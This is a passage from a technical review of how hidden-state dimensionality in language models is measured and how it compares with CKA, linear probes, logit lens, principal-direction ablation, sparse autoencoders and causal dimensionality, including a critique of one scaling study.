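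|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | 51 → 278 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | 51 → 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | 51 → 228 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | 103 → 84 |

Four of the eight medians come out at 51, the value that a limit of 50 components would produce.

If these limits existed, 501 would mean "more than 500". The fall for law would then be larger than the reported 45 per cent, which would strengthen that part of Anderson's case. But the constant value for mathematics would no longer be evidence that size leaves its geometry unchanged, because any change above 500 would go undetected.

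Anderson also infers that the larger model "untangled" its representations tenfold, because the ratio for law falls. Most of that fall comes from a rise in the median within answers, from 51 to 278, which may have happened only because the limit no longer applied. In one place, Anderson gives the ratio at 8 billion parameters as about 1.1, but it is 9.82 in the results.

The number of prompts limits comparisons between domains. With 164 programming problems, the count for code can't exceed 163 in any model, so its low values don't show that models represent code more simply than law.

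Some of Anderson's evidence doesn't depend on the suspected limits. For each answer, Anderson computed the cosine between the displacement from the first vector to the last and the average displacement. For law, the mean cosine rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one, and the 95 per cent interval for the increase was 0.14 to 0.30. The legal prompts also formed clearer clusters in the larger model, with a separation score of 0.26 instead of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The legal representations of these two models therefore seem to differ.

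However, the cosine also rose by 0.15 for science and 0.18 for code, with intervals that overlap the one for law. The 512-token limit on answers could explain part of the increase. An answer that reached the limit could end mid-sentence, while a finished answer ended with a stop marker. If the larger model finished more answers within the limit, more of them would end with a stop marker, which would make their last vectors more alike.

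Anderson also trained a small network to predict the last vector of a legal answer from the first two. A classifier identified the model's answer from these predictions in 63.6 per cent of cases, about 10 percentage points above the baseline. But the vectors came from the 8-billion-parameter model, so such predictions don't require the claimed transition.

Two other properties were similar at both sizes. The intrinsic dimension stayed between about 15 and 25, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results. The cosine between successive token-to-token steps was about −0.4, which Anderson interprets as an oscillation typical of transformers. Unrelated vectors would give a similar value. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are independent and each has total variance V, then (h₂ − h₁) · (h₃ − h₂) averages −V and each step has an average squared length of 2V, so the cosine is about −0.5.

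The two models also belong to different releases. Llama 3 can process about 8,000 tokens at once and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, which could affect how they represent long Supreme Court opinions. Anderson acknowledges that comparing two sizes can't distinguish a sharp transition from gradual compression, and recommends testing intermediate sizes and the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Separating size from everything else

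Published measurements of this kind of geometry cover models up to at least 70 billion parameters, in Anderson's study and in Doimo and colleagues' analysis of answer groups in Llama-3-70B. Barbero and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 405B, but they counted attention sinks and didn't measure dimensionality. Its weights are public, so the main obstacle to measuring its dimensionality is the cost of running it.

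A researcher could run a first test of Anderson's claim without training any models. The Qwen2.5 release includes public base models at seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researcher could give them all the same legal and mathematical prompts, using more prompts than the widest model has coordinates, and compute all the principal components. If the count for law fell gradually with size, there would be little reason to suspect a transition. An abrupt drop between two neighbouring sizes would need a closer look.

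The full experiment would train one architecture on the same data at many sizes, with several seeds per size. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in steps of 20 per cent takes 13 sizes. The number of seeds matters because runs may split into two groups, as they did in the addition experiments. If the split is even, all the seeds land in the same group 6 per cent of the time with five seeds and 0.2 per cent with ten. Training this many large models would be extremely expensive, so a realistic version would start with small models and a task on which their geometry already seems to change.

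Even if a jump appeared with every random seed, it would be a phase transition only in the loose sense, unless it also became sharper as something other than model size increased, such as the number of training tokens per parameter.

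## Do dimensionality measurements agree with other methods of analysing representations?

Dimensionality measurements agree only partly with other methods, mainly because the other methods measure different things. Li and colleagues removed the 50 highest-variance directions from the representations of six trained models, and accuracy on science questions hardly changed, even though these directions strongly influence every dimensionality measurement based on variance. Such measurements describe how a set of vectors is spread out. They don't show whether two sets arrange the same texts similarly, what a classifier can read from the vectors, or which directions affect the model's output.

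### Comparing two clouds

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, compares two sets of vectors that represent the same texts. It measures the distance between every pair of vectors within each set, then correlates the two lists of distances. Because RSA compares only distances, the two sets can come from models of different widths.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith and colleagues in 2019, uses inner products instead. Let the rows of X and Y be the vectors of the same texts in two clouds, each with its mean subtracted. The linear version is

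CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the clouds differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. With far more texts than coordinates, it is close to 0 if a text's position in one cloud has no linear relation to its position in the other.

Both measures can help to confirm a boundary between stages of depth, because neighbouring layers should be less alike across the boundary than within a stage. They can't confirm a number of dimensions. If Y keeps only some of the principal directions of X, the formula reduces to

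CKA(X, Y) = √( Σ(kept) λᵢ² / Σ(all) λᵢ² )

CKA squares the variances, as the participation ratio does, so large ones dominate. In the artificial spectrum with one variance of 100 and 99 variances of 1, keeping only the large direction gives a CKA of 0.995 with the original, although this removes about half of the variance and 99 of the 100 dimensions. Deleting only the large direction gives a CKA of 0.10.

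The participation ratio can be calculated from a CKA score. If all d directions are rescaled to the same variance, the CKA between the original and rescaled clouds is √(participation ratio / d). A low value of either the participation ratio or this CKA score therefore doesn't independently confirm a low value of the other.

Karasan reviews several attempts to test similarity measures against how networks behave. Ding and colleagues (2021) proposed that a measure should be sensitive, changing when a difference between representations affects the network's behaviour, and specific, staying the same when it doesn't. CKA could fail both criteria in the artificial example. If the network's behaviour depended only on the 99 small directions, removing them would leave CKA near 1, while removing the other direction would lower it to 0.10.

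The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde and colleagues, 2025) extends such comparisons to language, vision and graph models, with explicit criteria for when two models count as similar. Hayne and colleagues (2024) showed that common similarity measures can more closely track the information a linear classifier can decode than the information the network uses. Two layers can therefore look alike because both contain the same unused information.

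### Reading information out of a layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the vectors of one layer, for example to detect whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy on new examples suggests that the vectors contain this information in an easily readable form. But a probe can also memorise its training examples. If the vectors vary in r directions, a linear probe can usually fit any labels for r + 1 examples, so with 4,096 directions and 3,000 examples, perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the vectors contain the information.

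Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) estimate how much a probe memorises. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by learning each word's label separately. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. Scores of 97 per cent on the real task and 95 per cent on the control are weak evidence about the representation, while 92 and 60 per cent would be stronger.

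A drop in dimension need not lower a probe's accuracy. To separate two classes, a linear probe needs only one direction w, because it decides by the sign of w·h + b. Take a cloud with equal variance in 100 directions and stretch one of them by a factor of ten. The effective rank falls from 100 to 20, but the probe gives the same answers if its weight on that direction shrinks by a factor of ten. Deleting the one direction that separates the classes has the opposite result: the effective rank falls only from 100 to 99, while accuracy drops to chance. (With few training examples or a penalty on large weights, stretching can also affect a probe.)

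The logit lens avoids the memorisation problem because it needs no training. It applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer and checks which answer ranks first. Joshi and colleagues compared this readout with intrinsic dimension on multiple-choice questions. The rise and fall in dimension appeared only where the model's accuracy was well above baseline. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, the dimension of the feed-forward outputs peaked sharply, and accuracy rose as the dimension fell.

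On science and technology questions, the dimension curve was flatter, and the paper describes accuracy both as rising steadily and as jumping just after the peak. In the larger Pythia models, arithmetic accuracy began to rise right after the dimension reached a low point instead of a peak. So the dimension curve alone isn't a reliable way to find the layer where an answer becomes readable.

### Removing the directions with the most variance

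Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Li and colleagues either removed the leading principal directions or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each. The table gives their results for Pythia-1B, which has a width of 2,048. The last two columns show what an exact power law with α = 1 would give for 2,048 directions.

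| Directions kept | SciQ accuracy (measured) | CKA with full cloud (calculated) | Effective rank (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 1 | 280 |
| All except the top 10 | 0.849 | 0.24 | 770 |
| All except the top 50 | 0.835 | 0.11 | 1,190 |
| Top 10 only | 0.225 | 0.97 | 7 |
| Top 50 only | 0.318 | 0.99 | 24 |

The variance along a direction poorly predicts how much this task depends on that direction. In the power-law example, the top ten directions hold 36 per cent of the variance. Removing them would nearly triple the effective rank, yet the measured accuracy stayed about the same. CKA would rank the four reduced clouds almost in reverse order of accuracy.

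In all six models, removing the top 10 or 50 directions changed accuracy by at most 0.011, about the standard error for SciQ's 1,000 test questions. This may be because activations can vary widely along a direction between contexts but raise or lower the scores of all the answer options together, which leaves the top-scoring option the same. If so, removing these directions could do more damage when the model writes freely.

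The results for keeping only the top directions are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues report no control with random directions. Keeping ten random directions out of 2,048 would probably also fail, so the drop to 0.225 may only show that ten are too few. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.155 with its top ten, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The reduced model must have systematically ranked wrong options above the correct one, perhaps because they were shorter or used more common words.

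Li and colleagues conclude that measures should use the full spectrum. Effective rank does, but it weights each direction by its share of the variance. On SciQ, the directions outside the top 50 were enough for nearly full accuracy, which no measure of the spectrum alone could have predicted.

### More features than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder describes each vector as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

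f = σ(W(enc)(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W(dec) f + b

The encoder turns the vector h into a list f of feature strengths, and σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder uses the rest to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Each column of W(dec) is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping the number of active features small.

Superposition allows the dictionary to contain far more features than the vectors have coordinates. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight numbers, with each feature absent 95 per cent of the time. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22, although a count of the compressed representation's linear dimensions can't exceed eight.

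We therefore can't infer the number of features from effective rank. If 160 equally strong, independent features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the cloud has the same variance in every direction, so its effective rank is 20. With 320 such features, the effective rank would still be 20. Conversely, 20 features along 20 perpendicular directions can have an effective rank close to 1 if one feature varies far more than the others.

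The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, studied layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where vectors have 2,304 coordinates. They counted features that were active more than once per 10,000 opportunities, and found 15,973 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 249,566 in a dictionary of 1,048,576.

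Autoencoders can still provide evidence about changes with depth. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, took the 50 leading principal directions of the decoder at each layer and averaged the cosines of the angles between the subspaces of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 Small, the average was 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, little more than the 0.22 or so expected for random subspaces of this size, but above 0.9 for later layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the first value was 0.23, compared with about 0.13 for random subspaces, and later values ranged from 0.34 to an average of 0.51. This supports an abrupt change after the first layer of GPT-2 Small, although differences between separately trained autoencoders could contribute to the low overlap.

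### Testing features by switching them off

Researchers often consider a known feature recovered if its direction has a high cosine similarity with some column of an autoencoder's decoder. Bal used a threshold of 0.90, then switched off each matching autoencoder feature to see whether the output changed. It did not change for 17 of 22 matches in a poorly trained autoencoder and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one, and some of the ineffective matches had cosine similarities close to 1.

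The geometry of superposition explains part of this. Two features can lie on the same line but point in opposite directions. The cosine test usually ignores sign, so one decoder column can match both. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the matching autoencoder feature never activates for the feature that points the opposite way from the column. Switching the autoencoder feature off in that case changes nothing, although pushing the representation along the same line still changes the output strongly.

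Bal also tested 83 concepts in a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Only seven met the 0.90 threshold, and one of these had no effect when switched off. A few decoder columns were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a nearest match alone is weak evidence that a column represents a concept.

Cho and colleagues tested features that respond to a single word and its variants. After correction for the number of tests, switching off a feature lowered the model's score for its word on average in 178 of 208 layer conditions. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.52, and 58 per cent of features changed the score by more than 0.1. For content nouns, such as names of objects, the average drop was 0.06, and 13 per cent of features changed the score by that much.

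The results also depended on how the autoencoder was trained. With the LlamaScope family of autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. Features from two other families were harder to replace, even when the families were compared on the same model. A feature's causal importance therefore depends partly on the autoencoder.

### Causal dimensionality

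Sarkar and Deka proposed a dimension count based on effects instead of variance. Let y be the model's scores for all tokens in the vocabulary and h the representation at one layer. The matrix J = ∂y/∂h describes how small changes in h affect the scores. Averaging over texts gives

Σ = E[ JᵀJ ]

The causal dimensionality κ is the effective rank of Σ, where vᵀΣv is the average squared change in the scores for a small change v. The variance of the cloud along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix. The effective ranks of Σ and C can be equal even if the two matrices describe entirely different directions. For example, if a cloud varied in 50 directions and the output responded only to 50 others, both effective ranks could be 50, although none of the variation would affect the output.

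Sarkar and Deka thought calculating Σ would take too much computation, so they estimated κ indirectly with sparse autoencoders. They scored each feature by multiplying its strength by the gradient of a measure of change in the output, then averaging the size of the result over 200 texts. The resulting ranking of 1,000 features correlated at 0.84 with the ranking from exact interventions that swapped in other activations. The correlation fell to 0.36 when the interventions set features to zero, and to 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero, when they set features to their average.

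They called a feature causal if its score exceeded a threshold, chosen so that 2 per cent of the features in the smallest dictionary passed, then kept this threshold for larger dictionaries. As the dictionary doubled in size six times, the number of causal features went from 328 to 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. It therefore grew 4.35-fold overall, while the number of active features grew 15.6-fold. To the last four values they fitted

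N(m) = κ(1 − exp(−m/τ))

where m is the size of the dictionary and τ sets how quickly the curve levels off. The fit gives κ ≈ 1,990, or 86 per cent of the 2,304 coordinates.

This estimate is mostly extrapolation. The count almost doubled in the last step, with no sign of levelling off. The 95 per cent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, although κ can't exceed 2,304. The slower growth of causal features also depends on the threshold. At a tenth of the original threshold, their number grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features, and the result failed a robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had set in advance. An appendix reports growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth in the main text at 0.3 times the original.

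Counting features isn't the same as counting dimensions either. In another set of dictionaries, where the average number of active features could vary with size, the count reached 28,801, so many features must have shared directions. The proof that links the count to κ also uses the number of eigenvalues above a threshold as a lower bound on effective rank. The artificial spectrum is a counterexample, because all 100 of its values exceed 0.5 but its effective rank is only 20.

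Sarkar and Deka checked their feature count against random baselines. With a random decoder, 225 features still passed the threshold, compared with 328 for the trained one. With a random encoder, 3,040 passed, because almost every feature became active. The count therefore depends heavily on which features the encoder activates, and much less on whether the decoder has learned meaningful directions.

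In a further test, they trained autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known causal directions in 64 dimensions. None of the 24 runs recovered any of these directions, even at a cosine threshold of 0.3. Ten random directions would produce about four matches above that threshold by chance, so the complete failure may indicate a problem with the test.

The claim that κ doesn't grow with model size has little support. Sarkar and Deka found 328 causal features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but they had set each model's threshold so that 2 per cent of 16,384 features would pass. Applying the larger model's threshold to the smaller one gave 336 features, which suggests that the two models have similar distributions of scores. But they tested the larger model with only one dictionary size, so they couldn't estimate its κ.

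The study doesn't measure the spread of the activations at the same layer, so κ can't be compared directly with effective rank. If κ really were 86 per cent of the width, the output would respond to most directions, including many with little variance. That would fit the finding that models can answer SciQ questions without their leading directions. But a random matrix that maps 2,304 coordinates to 256,000 scores would also respond almost equally to every direction, so a high κ needs to be compared with the κ of an untrained model.

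A more direct estimate may be practical. If z is a list of random signs, one backward pass gives the gradient of z·y, which is Jᵀz, and the average of (Jᵀz)(Jᵀz)ᵀ is JᵀJ. By the sampling rule for the participation ratio, nine passes per coordinate, or about 21,000 in total, should be enough for a rough estimate. Sarkar and Deka's exact method would need about 460,000 passes for 200 texts. One could then compute Σ and C from the same representations and use the trace of ΣC to measure, to a first approximation, how much of the variation affects the output.

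### Forecasting performance

Geometry is useful for forecasting only if it improves on predictions from loss and model size. Chakraborty and colleagues correlated effective rank, participation ratio and the uncertainty of next-token predictions with scores on three benchmarks across eight models. All nine correlations were negative, from −0.32 to −0.75, but the only statistically significant one involved prediction uncertainty. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

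The geometric measures tracked scores more closely on a task that Chakraborty and colleagues designed, in which models continue a sequence of symbols. The correlation was −0.79 for participation ratio and −0.71 for effective rank, before any correction for multiple tests. On Dyck-languages, a similar task from an existing benchmark, the rank correlation with effective rank was −0.69, which was not quite statistically significant.

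Larger models usually score higher, so a measure that changes with size will correlate with performance even if it adds nothing. A partial correlation removes the linear effect of size:

r(partial) = (r_gp − r_gs·r_ps) / √((1 − r_gs²)(1 − r_ps²))

Suppose a measure has a correlation of −0.80 with performance and −0.85 with model size, and size has a correlation of 0.85 with performance. The partial correlation between the measure and performance, controlling for size, is then only −0.28. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the correlation for prediction uncertainty on TruthfulQA, a test of false beliefs, weakened similarly, from −0.80 to −0.29.

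The main analysis controls for model size only when testing prediction uncertainty. Effective rank and participation ratio correlated less strongly with model size (−0.41 and −0.51), so controlling for it might weaken the results for these two measures less. But the analysis divided both measures by the number of available directions, and values normalised this way tend to fall as models get wider.

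Joshi and colleagues studied 28 models and found that the intrinsic dimension of the final layer had little predictive value. In the LLaMA family, lower dimension correlated with higher accuracy on several datasets, but the strength of the correlation varied widely. The correlation disappeared when they considered only models that beat the baseline. The measure may therefore have distinguished models that could do a task from models that were guessing, without ranking the capable ones.

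Correlations between training checkpoints, such as those Li and colleagues report for SciQ, don't show that geometry adds predictive value either, because loss also changes during training. A better test would be to predict benchmark scores from loss and model size, add a geometric measure, and check whether predictions improve for model families left out of the fit. Eight models are too few for this, since fitting an intercept and three predictors leaves four degrees of freedom. Wu and Papyan's design is better because their 21 models differed only in data order, which holds size constant, but they used loss itself as the outcome. None of these studies shows that geometry improves a forecast based on both loss and size.

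| Method | Question it answers | Agreement with dimensionality | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | Do two clouds arrange the same texts alike? | CKA shares the participation ratio's emphasis on large variances | CKA can stay near 1 when most directions disappear |
| Linear probes | Can a classifier read this information? | Accuracy can stay the same when dimension falls | Memorisation; readable information may be unused |
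| Logit lens | Does the final readout already give the answer? | Accuracy often rises after a peak in dimension | In arithmetic, it rose after a low point |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which sparse features can rebuild the vectors? | Decoder subspaces change sharply after GPT-2 Small's first layer | Feature count depends on dictionary size; some matches have no effect |
| Removing principal directions | Does a task depend on these directions? | Little: removing the top 50 barely affected SciQ accuracy | No control with random directions |
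| Causal dimensionality | To how many directions does the output respond? | No direct comparison | Estimate depends on threshold and extrapolation |
| Forecasting from geometry | Does geometry predict performance? | Some negative correlations, mostly weak or uncertain | No test that controls for both loss and size |
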